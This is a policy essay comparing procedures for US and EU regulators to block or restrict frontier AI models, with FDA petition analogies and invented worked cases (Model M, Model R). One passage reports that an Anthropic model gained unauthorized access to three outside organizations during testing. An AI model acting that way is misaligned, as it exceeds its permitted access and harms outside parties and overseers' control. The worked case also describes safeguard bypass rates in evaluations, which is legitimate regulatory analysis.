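Drug companies have used a procedure meant for the public to delay their competitors. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to take or refuse an action. Makers of brand-name drugs have often filed these petitions asking the agency not to approve a cheaper generic version. Even a few months' delay can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the brand-name company.

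Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, examined all 1,790 citizen petitions that the FDA received from 2000 to 2012. They judged that 249 could have delayed a generic drug. These petitions rose from 4% of the total in 2000 to 20% in 2012. Companies most commonly filed them in the six months before the FDA approved the generic, which looks like a last attempt to keep it off the market.

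Carrier and Minniti, in *Citizen Petitions*, looked at every petition against a pending generic drug from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA denied 92%. Teva filed eight petitions against generic versions of one multiple sclerosis drug. Bayer filed a petition the day before its patent on a contraceptive device expired.

The denial rate depends on how one counts petitions that partly succeed. According to the FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, the agency denied 71% of the 265 petitions resolved between fiscal years 2008 and 2023, granted 4% and partly granted 22%, and petitioners withdrew the rest.

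A high denial rate does not show bad faith either. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* found that the FDA also denied 87.3% of petitions from individuals, nonprofits and public bodies between 2001 and 2013. A few of the petitions it did not deny were valuable. For example, the Illinois attorney general partly succeeded with a petition for a prominent warning about tendon ruptures on a group of antibiotics.

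It is also unclear how much the rivals' petitions delayed approval. In *Did Citizen Petitions Prolong the Number of Approval Days of Generic Drugs?*, Fahim and Ngorsuraches (2019) found that approval took an average of 1,183 days for generics that faced a petition and 863 days for the rest. But only 45 of their 289 applications had no petition, and companies may prefer to petition against generics of complicated or profitable drugs, which could take longer to approve anyway.

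The FDA reports very little delay from petitions. It attributed one delay of 28 days to a petition in fiscal year 2016 and none in 2017, according to a correction in its *Annual CDER Reports to Congress*. Carrier and Minniti are more suspicious, because the agency approved six generics on the same day it rejected petitions against them. The FDA may have held back the approvals until it had dealt with the petitions, or held back its responses to the petitions until the generics were ready. The true delay is probably greater than the FDA reports but less than 320 days per drug.

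Petitions also take up the regulator's time. Since 2012 the FDA has had 150 days to answer each of these petitions, and it admits it has met the deadline partly by taking staff off other work, including petitions about drug safety. Congress set the deadline to prevent abuse, but the deadline also let companies push their complaints ahead of more important ones.

### Does procedure slow agencies down?

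If having to give reasons and face court review makes an agency very slow, companies that dislike regulation can benefit from the delay even if they win none of their arguments. Wagner and colleagues cite a 1991 estimate that lawsuits delayed workplace safety standards by an average of two years. A trade association could pay its lawyers up to $640 an hour and still save its members money.

The law professor Thomas McGarity argued in 1992 that rulemaking had become "ossified". Since the 1970s, courts had demanded such thorough explanations that agencies took years to finish rules, abandoned some, or avoided making rules at all. McGarity also blamed Congress and the White House, but less than the courts.

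*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this claim against 2,792 rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. The department issued over 50% more rules a year after 1975 than in the two decades before, and it completed 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% earlier. But it became slower, finishing about 65% of its rules within a year of proposing them, down from about 90% before 1976. Few rules took more than two years, and just 17 took five or more.

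The later rules were also better explained. The average final rule from the department's National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 an agency could state that it had considered "all relevant matters presented" without saying what they were.

Pierce (2014), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study had omitted the slowest part of the process, the work an agency does before it publishes a proposal. Studies that include this work find that rulemaking takes six to eight years in total. Pierce also objected that most Interior Department rules are routine, while the ossification thesis is about controversial rules with large economic effects.

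Other tests have mostly contradicted McGarity. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed up some rules. They later surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and reported in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025) that these agencies issue many rules and seem to do so quickly, though the leaders may overstate their own agencies' speed.

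Both sides could be right, because the typical rule may move fairly quickly while the most disputed ones take years. Rules about frontier models would probably be among the disputed ones. Even the speeds that Yackee and Yackee find reassuring are slow for AI, since several generations of models appear within two years. An agency would do better to put its procedure and legal standard in a general rule and its test methods in a document it can update within weeks.

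### A regulator with very few companies to regulate

A frontier AI regulator would depend on a handful of developers for early access to models, much of its technical knowledge, and many of the people it might hire, whereas the EPA could learn about pollution controls from hundreds of factories. If one developer became less cooperative, the regulator could lose information about a large part of the field.

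Agency staff may also leave to become lobbyists. Dwidar and Thomas argue that groups with former agency officials as lobbyists are unusually successful, because influencing a regulator takes inside knowledge that newcomers lack. An AI agency would be small, and its former testers would know which results worried their colleagues.

The companies may also write the standards. For instance, the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting includes how much a flaw adds to what existing tools can already do, a factor that supports Anthropic's side of the Fable 5 dispute. The factor is sensible regardless of Anthropic's interests. A regulator could adopt the scale, but should first ask people who don't sell models what it leaves out.

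Unlike the factories, frontier developers compete with one another, which gives them one advantage as sources of information. A rival has the skill and the motive to notice when a test is too easy on another developer's model, but the same motive makes its tips less trustworthy. Amazon had mixed interests when it reportedly gave a tip about Fable 5, because it had invested in Anthropic but also sells its own models.

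Officials should consider a tip even if its source might profit from it. They should tell the developer about the source's financial interest, unless this would expose a confidential informant, and have someone independent repeat the test behind the tip. They should also run the test on the source's own models. The 2007 drug law is a useful precedent because it requires petitioners to certify when they learned of the problem and whether anyone is paying them to raise it.

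### Would regulation entrench Anthropic and OpenAI?

Some critics think the leading developers ask for regulation because it would keep out competitors. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy" based on frightening people.

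The economic argument is that many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. If getting a model approved cost $20 million, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 4% for one that earns $500 million. A long wait for approval also does more damage to a company with only one product. Established developers would know the officials and might have helped to design the tests.

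Altman replied that the rules should apply only above a capability threshold and leave smaller companies and open-source projects alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. Anthropic had also supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the main duties in California's SB 53.

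These replies are convincing for start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but less so for a company trying to build its own frontier model, because it would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. A capability threshold could apply to it before it had much revenue.

The companies' motives are unclear from their behaviour. OpenAI opposed California's stricter SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic learned from the June order how damaging government power over releases could be. But legislators can judge a proposal without knowing why its supporters want it. A duty to publish a safety framework costs little to meet and would hardly protect anyone from competition. A licence that takes six months to obtain could protect the established companies a great deal, even if they wanted it for safety. The government could reduce this effect by charging fees in proportion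 to revenue, testing a new developer's first model for free, and answering every applicant within the same deadline.

### Rules against capture

The best protection against favouritism is a duty to treat models with similar capabilities alike. An agency that restricted one model would have to run the same test on its closest competitors, then either restrict those too or explain the difference. In an emergency, it could do this after issuing the order but before anyone confirmed or extended it. Better safeguards might explain the difference, so the agency would need to compare safeguards as well as capabilities. A nervous official could comply by restricting every model, so the agency should still have to show that each restriction would prevent some harm.

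Published contact logs would cost little and help outsiders detect influence through expertise. Wagner and colleagues could count the early contacts only because the EPA had recorded them, though the law did not require it to. Haeder and Yackee, in a study described by the Center for Progressive Reform, used meeting records from the White House office that reviews regulations and found that more lobbying there was associated with larger changes to the rules. An AI agency could publish the date, participants and general subject of each meeting without revealing test results. However, a log cannot correct an imbalance, and officials may move sensitive conversations to places where they aren't logged.

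Public interest groups also need money to use what they learn. A levy on the largest developers could pay for engineers and lawyers to challenge both releases and restrictions, provided that neither the developers nor the agency chose who received the money. Funding joint submissions might work especially well, since the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* reports Dwidar's finding that agencies respond more to coalitions of different kinds of organization. Congress could also create duties that these groups could easily enforce, such as fixed dates for publishing reasons, and the air pollution cases suggest that the groups would enforce them.

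Limits on petitions need more care, because a company's eighth petition is probably a delaying tactic but a researcher's second might contain a new discovery. The FDA's experience suggests penalizing abuse without restricting who may petition. By law, a petition cannot hold up a generic drug unless the agency finds that delay is necessary to protect public health. In 2019 the FDA added that it would publicly identify petitions filed mainly for delay and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission. The FDA received 25 petitions against pending drugs in fiscal year 2017, according to RAPS's *FDA Raises Concerns With 505(q) Petitions*. It received four in 2023, and none delayed an approval. Feldman's and Carrier's studies, which found that reform had failed, end before this decline. The FDA thinks its new policy may have contributed to the decline.

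For frontier models, the most important of these rules is that a petition alone should not delay a release. An automatic delay of 150 days, the time the FDA has to answer, could leave a model a generation out of date by the time it was released. If a repeat petition contained no new evidence, the agency could also reject it in one sentence. The agency should be slower than the FDA to assume bad faith, because a generic copies a drug that doctors have prescribed for years, while a new model may have dangers that only a competitor has noticed.

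Rotating the evaluators would make them less dependent on any one company. An evaluator that expected to move on would have less reason to hold back over redactions, as METR has admitted doing. But there are too few qualified organizations to replace the whole team every year, and a new team would need months to learn a company's systems. A compromise would be to follow US accounting law, which lets an audit firm keep a public company as a client but requires the partner in charge to change after five years. For AI the period should be shorter, perhaps two years, and the regulator, rather than the developer, should choose the next evaluator.

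## Procedural rights under the EU AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, regulates frontier models under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024. It can already choose who tests a model, and it can tell the developer to withdraw the model from the European market and fine it for refusing. The developer has a right to be given reasons, to reply and to appeal to a court, which is far more than US export law gave Anthropic in June 2026. People who object when the Commission does not act have very few rights.

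The Commission's first cases had not gone beyond requests for information by early December 2026, so the following case is invented. An American developer sells Model M in the EU. A panel of scientists suspects that the model helps unskilled criminals attack hospital networks, and an Irish company that builds software on it suspects that the developer has concealed a serious incident.

| Step | Who learns of it | Who may respond | Time allowed |
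|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' alert | The Commission's AI Office | The scientists, if the office wants more information | Two weeks for the office to decide |
| Irish company's complaint | The AI Office | Nobody has a stated right to | None stated |
| Request for information or access | The developer | The developer | Set in each request |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | The developer | The developer | At least 10 working days, or afterwards if urgent |
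| Preliminary findings before a fine | The developer | The developer, in writing | At least 21 days |
| Final decision | The developer | The developer, by suing | Two months, plus ten days |

### An alert or a complaint

*Article 90* of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has up to 60 independent experts, and under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) a majority of them must vote for the alert. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

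The two-week limit starts only when the AI Office has all the information it asked for. Before acting, the Office informs a board of representatives from the member states. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert and does not have to explain why. No one has to tell the developer about the alert at this stage.

The Irish company can complain under Article 89, which covers "downstream providers", meaning companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. It has to identify itself and explain which rule it thinks the developer broke. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the company will get a reference number, and the AI Office will tell it if the complaint is ineligible. The Digital Services Act gives a Facebook user whose post is removed a clearer right to an answer than the company has here.

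### Questions and tests

The AI Office may begin with an informal "structured dialogue" with the developer. The Commission can then request information under Article 91, and the request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a wider risk, it can test the model under Article 92 or appoint outside experts to do so. A request for access to the model must include reasons.

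*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can require of a developer when it tests a model. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after enforcement began. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code, or the same access that the developer's own employees have, whereas OpenAI's evaluators had to negotiate for much less access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.

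The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto one. When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence, but it counts against organizations such as METR, which have much of the relevant experience because they have worked with those developers.

The rules on testing do not require the Commission to share the results with the developer. The developer may therefore first hear of a bad result when the Commission proposes to act on it.

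### Taking the model off the market

If the testers conclude that Model M makes attacks on hospitals much easier, the Commission can "request" under Article 93 that the developer reduce the risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Despite the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The developer can instead offer commitments, such as a stronger classifier, and the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

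The Act sets a clearer test for safeguards than for withdrawal, even though withdrawal is the more severe measure. The Commission can ask for safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can ask for a withdrawal wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality should stop it from asking for a withdrawal when blocking one type of request would be enough.

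Article 94 gives the developer the procedural rights in Article 18 of an older law on product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). The Commission must state the "exact grounds" for its decision, send it to the developer without delay, and explain how and by when the developer can appeal. It must normally hear the developer before deciding. In an emergency it can act at once, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the decision promptly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic would probably not have met the requirement to state exact grounds.

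If the developer had two weeks to answer questions and the tests took four weeks, the ordinary route from alert to withdrawal would take about ten weeks. The new procedural rules therefore include a faster route. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The rules set no maximum length for such an order.

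A developer might argue that the Commission had no power to write this rule. The Act requires the Commission to make detailed arrangements and "procedural safeguards" for cases about fines, and an emergency ban is hard to describe as either. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it take models off the market. No court has decided the point, and the first developer to receive such an order would have good reason to raise it.

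### The general duties behind the Act

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU requires the Commission to state the reasons for its legal acts, whatever the AI Act says. The EU courts require an explanation clear enough for the affected person to understand the decision and for judges to review it. As under the US *Chenery* rule, the Commission must normally give its reasons with the decision and cannot supply them for the first time in court. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies regardless of the AI Act, repeats this duty and gives people the right to be heard before an individual decision that would harm them, and to see their file, subject to legitimate secrecy.

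In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the EU's Court of Justice applied these duties to a technical decision. A German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying customs duty. The Commission refused because a group of experts had advised that a European company made an equivalent. The Court declared the decision invalid because nothing showed that the experts knew enough about the university's fields of research, the university had no chance to explain its needs to them, and the Commission did not adequately explain its decision.

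The Court added that such safeguards matter even more when judges leave the technical assessment to officials. Model M's developer could use this case to ask what the testers knew about hospital networks and whether anyone had listened to its engineers.

### The fine

If the developer keeps selling Model M, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer can reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes of evidence.

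The developer can also see every document that the findings mention, with other people's secrets redacted. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted versions, but they cannot share them with the developer's staff. This resembles an American protective order. Internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel stay confidential, so the developer might never learn that 25 of the panel's 60 scientists had voted against the alert.

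In EU competition cases, a company can ask for an oral hearing, and a hearing officer from outside the investigating team handles disputes over access to the file. The AI rules provide for neither. The Commission investigates the developer, decides which documents the developer can see, and imposes any fine.

These detailed rights to see the file apply to fines but not to a withdrawal under Article 93, where the developer would have to rely on the Charter. Courts traditionally give the strongest procedural protection against punishment, and a withdrawal may be urgent. But a large developer can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying a fine while it appeals, whereas it cannot recover the months its model was off the market. The Commission could at least give the developer access to the file soon after an urgent withdrawal.

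### In the EU courts

The developer would sue in the General Court, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The Act gives the judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over the fine, so they can cancel, reduce or increase it. Suppose the Commission fines the developer €200 million for an eight-month violation. If the judges find that the violation lasted only four months, they can set the fine at €100 million themselves.

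The judges have less power over the withdrawal, which they can annul but not replace with a decision of their own. They decide questions of law for themselves and defer more on technical judgments. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a case about a blocked merger, the Court of Justice said that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. Judges applying this test could catch a mistake in how the testers ran an evaluation, but would probably leave the evaluation's design to the Commission.

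The Commission can act before the science is settled. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the lower EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though a scientific committee had seen no immediate danger to public health. The court held that officials could not act on a purely hypothetical risk and had to answer the committee's opinion with scientific reasons of their own. The Commission would therefore need good evidence to restrict Model M if its own panel thought the model was safe.

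Suing does not suspend the withdrawal. The developer would have to ask for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. Lost sales rarely qualify. A full ruling would take much longer. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, challenged a decision under another EU technology law, the case took eight months even on a fast track. Intel waited more than 12 years for the General Court to cancel a fine from 2009. The developer would probably have replaced Model M before the court ruled.

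Unlike the US Administrative Procedure Act, EU law allows damages for a sufficiently serious breach, but the award can be very small. Schneider Electric claimed about €1.66 billion after the Commission unlawfully blocked its merger without properly telling it about one of the objections, and eventually received €50,000.

### If the Commission does nothing

If the Commission opens proceedings because of the Irish company's complaint and later wants to close them, it must first let the company give its views. The company has no such right if the Commission never opens proceedings.

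The company could then use Article 265 of the Treaty, which lets a person call on an EU institution to act and sue if the institution has not taken a position within two months. But the Commission can end that case by refusing in writing, and it is unclear whether the company could challenge the refusal. In competition cases, the Commission must examine a complaint carefully and give reasons for rejecting it, and the complainant can challenge the rejection in court. People who ask the Commission to pursue a member state for breaking EU law have no comparable right. The company's position looks more like that of a competition complainant, because the AI Act gives it an express right to complain, but the Act does not mention a duty to issue a decision on the complaint.

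A hospital that fears attacks using Model M cannot file this kind of complaint. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, excludes complaints about the duties of model developers. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority, but under Article 88 only the Commission can enforce the rules on models. The hospital could send its evidence to the scientific panel, which may alert the Commission. The hospital could also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot force the Commission to act.

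A person suing over a decision addressed to someone else must usually show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The test for individual concern comes from *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), in which a German importer of clementines challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the import duty. The Court held that the decision had to affect the importer because of something that set him apart from everyone else, as it would an addressee. He lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

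This test is hard to meet for anyone who shares a risk with many others. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that EU climate laws were too weak to protect them. The Court of Justice accepted that climate change may affect each person differently, but held that this did not make the laws of individual concern to the families. The hospital would face the same objection, since all other hospitals are exposed too.

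The test would also exclude most of Model M's customers if the Commission withdrew the model. American retailers can sue over lost sales, whereas the thousands of European companies that lost the model would each be in the same position as the clementine importer. EU law is therefore more even-handed than US standing rules, but only because it also excludes most of the people who want the model back. A customer with a contract might still reach the EU courts indirectly, by suing the developer for breach in a national court and asking that court to refer the validity of the withdrawal to the Court of Justice.

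### The first investigations

The Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

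The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the Hugging Face hack and another incident from the summer, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. If it opens proceedings, neither company would have the right to see the file until the preliminary findings.

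The companies' best defence may be that both incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses before release "for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping activities", in the words of a recital quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024). Most duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, which Huxiu's article calls a structural gap in the law.

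Andrš (2026) replies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models that a company never releases. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 helps the Commission because it requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. But that duty applies only to models the Act already covers, so the word "development" cannot by itself remove the exemption.

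The Commission therefore has a stronger case if the model was already on sale when the company tested it than if nobody outside the company had used it. At least one of OpenAI's models was unreleased. If the Commission fines either company, the EU courts can decide for themselves what the exemption means. If it accepts binding commitments instead, the question may remain unresolved, much as Anthropic's deal with the US government did not settle whether using a model remotely is an export.

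## Proposals for a power to block release, with a worked procedure

The European Commission has a legal power to take a model off the market. Congress has not given any US agency a power written specifically for this, so the Commerce Department used export law in June 2026. Companies and members of Congress published several plans for a better system that year. They differ most over whether the government should have to convince a judge before it stops a model or only afterwards.

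### The companies' plans

Anthropic published its plan on 10 June, the day after it released Claude Fable 5 and two days before the order that took the model down. In an accompanying essay, according to Khan, Dario Amodei proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of the plan, argues that models are improving too fast for published test results alone to be enough.

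In the full framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests letting an agency act on any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and outside evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from its models "as deployed", even with safeguards.

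The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic lists three safeguards against abuse of this power. First, the agency would have to ask a court for each remedy. It might impose one provisionally if danger were imminent, but that remedy would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Second, the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Third, it would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers would have access to fast judicial review.

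Limiting the agency to listed violations would make it hard to punish a company for annoying an official. But it would also make the evaluator the gatekeeper, because the agency could not act on a danger that government testers found but both the developer and the evaluator had missed. The Amazon report about Fable 5 would have counted only if the evaluator agreed with it. Anthropic partly addresses this by suggesting that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The rule on access is also useful, because it would make complaints like those about Apollo Research's limited access at OpenAI grounds for action. The words "as deployed" are a weakness, because they leave it unclear whether the agency could stop a dangerous model before its first release.

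OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June, would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

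Khan objects that this system works least well when CAISI is busiest, and suggests giving the agency a short extension instead of granting permission automatically. That seems better, though an underfunded agency might need the extension every time. OpenAI would keep companies liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk reports and hire licensed "independent verification organizations" to check them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists civil penalties and injunctions for companies that do not comply. According to a supportive opinion article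 in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous.

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising part of the draft, as Capitol Releases describes, and introduced the result in July.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government would no longer have to ask a court first. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

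The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would have to give facts and reasons in writing, would last 90 days, and could be renewed only on a new finding. Every order would have to state what would lead the Secretary to lift it, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June letter did not do.

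One of the bill's definitions excludes risks from information that people can already get from a source other than an AI model of this general kind. The exclusion would therefore not cover Anthropic's best argument about Fable 5, that rival models could do the same thing. The company could still argue that the model's help was already "publicly available", a phrase the bill uses in its rule on weapons.

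The bill would also be the only legal route for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid the bill by giving a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign militaries.

The bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee vote that month and for new rules on containing models. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it becomes law first.

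Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. They had not published any text by mid-September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the talks.

The clearest licensing bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, is older and has lapsed. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models before release. The office would have had 90 days for each review and could have prohibited a release, with an explanation to the developer. An appeal to the Commerce Secretary could have taken another 90 days, bringing the total wait to about six months.

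| Plan | Who can block a model | Ground | Reasons | Who can challenge a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | A court, at an agency's request | Four listed violations | The agency's case in court | The developer |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | None | The developer publishes the findings and its response | Nobody needs to |
| Great American AI Act draft | A court, at an attorney general's request | A verifier finds the product too dangerous | The attorney general's case in court | The developer |
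| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written facts and reasons in a final order | The developer at a hearing; probably customers too, in court |
| 2024 Senate bill | An under secretary of Commerce | Poorly controlled weapons or cyber risks | An explanation to the developer | The developer, to the Secretary |

### Who has to persuade the judge

If the government must go to court before blocking a release, it normally has to prove its case, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the agency can block the release first, the developer has to show that the decision was unlawful or unreasonable, and loses if the judge is unsure.

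Suppose the evidence suggests a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. The government would lose if it had to prove that the model was probably dangerous. But an agency that had already restricted the model could win on the same evidence, because a judge might find it reasonable to act on a 30% chance of a very large harm. Congress could reduce this difference through its choice of what the government must prove. Anthropic's plan refers to a "significant risk", which the government could prove even if the harm was unlikely.

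The order of events also determines who bears the burden of delay. If the model stays on sale during the case, the public faces the risk and the developer gains from every postponement. If it is off the market, the developer and its customers lose money and the agency has little reason to hurry.

Under the invented figures used earlier for emergency orders, restricting a model first has a lower expected cost only if the chance of danger is above one in six. At a 10% chance, the expected cost of a 30-day case would be $270 million with the model off the market and $150 million with it on sale. The agency should therefore be able to act first only when its early evidence is strong.

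Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must share all the information behind the order at the developer's hearing and show that adequate evidence supports it. But the Secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision. In court, the developer would have to show that the order was arbitrary and capricious, the ordinary test for agency decisions.

No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The order against Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have begun and ended without a judge examining the evidence.

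Anthropic's option of a provisional remedy handles this better. The government could protect the public at once but would have to win in court to keep the restriction in place. The judge would need a firm deadline, though, because a harmful model could return if the case moved slowly.

### Is a licence to release a model a restraint on speech?

A developer could argue that any such system violates the First Amendment, because the government would be deciding in advance what people may publish. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein made this argument about an encryption program called Snuffle, which he could not publish freely without an arms export licence. A federal trial court agreed that his source code was speech. An appeals court panel later distinguished source code from object code, which gives instructions to a machine, but the case set no binding precedent.

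Mark and Scher, who support approval rules for dangerous models, use this distinction in reply. They argue that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which nobody reads as a message. They accept that the Constitution probably protects text people create with a model, but they expect courts to allow an approval system with proper procedures. Critics can answer that a model's main function is to produce language, so it is hard to separate what it does from what it expresses.

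The Supreme Court's cases on licensing speech are also relevant to who should go to court first. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema operator showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Court held that a censor must quickly go to court and prove its case, and that any restraint in the meantime must be brief. In 2002 the Court did not require these steps for permits to hold large events in a Chicago park, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say.

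If courts treated a model licence like film censorship, Anthropic's court-first plan would be much legally safer than the FRONTIER Act. If they treated it like a park permit, clear standards and ordinary court review might be enough. An order based on a model's measured ability to break into computers has a good chance of being treated like a park permit, but an order that objected to the model's political answers would not be.

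### A model blocked

In this invented case, Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act with a few additions, and a large developer plans to release Model R on day 15. In the table, "law" means existing US law, "proposal" means a published bill or plan, and "illustrative" means a choice made for this example.

| Day | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer files its safety report, and its outside evaluator starts testing | Proposal |
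| 10 | The evaluator reports an imminent catastrophic risk | Proposal |
| 12 | The evaluator refers the case to the Commerce Secretary | Proposal (72 hours allowed) |
| 13 | The Secretary sends the developer the evidence and asks for a reply within a day | Proposal for notice; illustrative for the evidence and deadline |
| 14 | A provisional order blocks general release | Proposal |
| 17 | The developer answers and asks for a hearing | Proposal (10 days allowed) |
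| 28 | The Secretary issues a final order with reasons | Proposal (30 days allowed for the hearing decision) |
| 30 | The developer sues | Proposal for the court; law for the arbitrary-and-capricious test |
| 44 | The court rules | Illustrative |

Model R completes 45 of 150 cyberattack tasks when its safeguards are bypassed, compared with 24 for the best model already on sale. The bypass works in 70 of 200 attempts. The evaluator judges that a single attack on water companies using the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage.

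On day 17 the developer submits a response that includes a new classifier. The evaluator tries the bypass again, and it works in 24 of 200 attempts, an improvement but still above the Secretary's limit of 5. The developer asks to release the model with cybersecurity requests blocked. The Secretary replies that this would rely on the same blocking that does not yet work.

The public version of the final order gives these figures, explains the limit and states what would end the restriction. The confidential version, for the developer and the judge, adds the wording of the bypass and the transcripts. Customers would have waited two weeks for the public version, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

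In court, the developer argues that a limit of 5 is too strict. The judge upholds the order because the Secretary explained the choice and considered the narrower option. The engineers keep working during this time, and on day 50 the bypass succeeds in only 4 of 200 attempts. The developer applies to have the order lifted, and the bill gives the Secretary 14 days to decide. The Secretary lifts the order on day 60, and Model R goes on sale 45 days late.

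The developer lost its appeal but learned from the reasons what to fix. If both sides had used all the time the bill allows, the final order could have come as late as day 59, and the developer could not have gone to court before then.

### The same model released over an objection

Now suppose Model R completes only 27 of the 150 tasks, and its rival still completes 24. A hospital security researcher with early access thinks one hour per task is too short. She gives the model eight hours for each of 20 tasks, and it completes 9.

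| Day | Step | Status |
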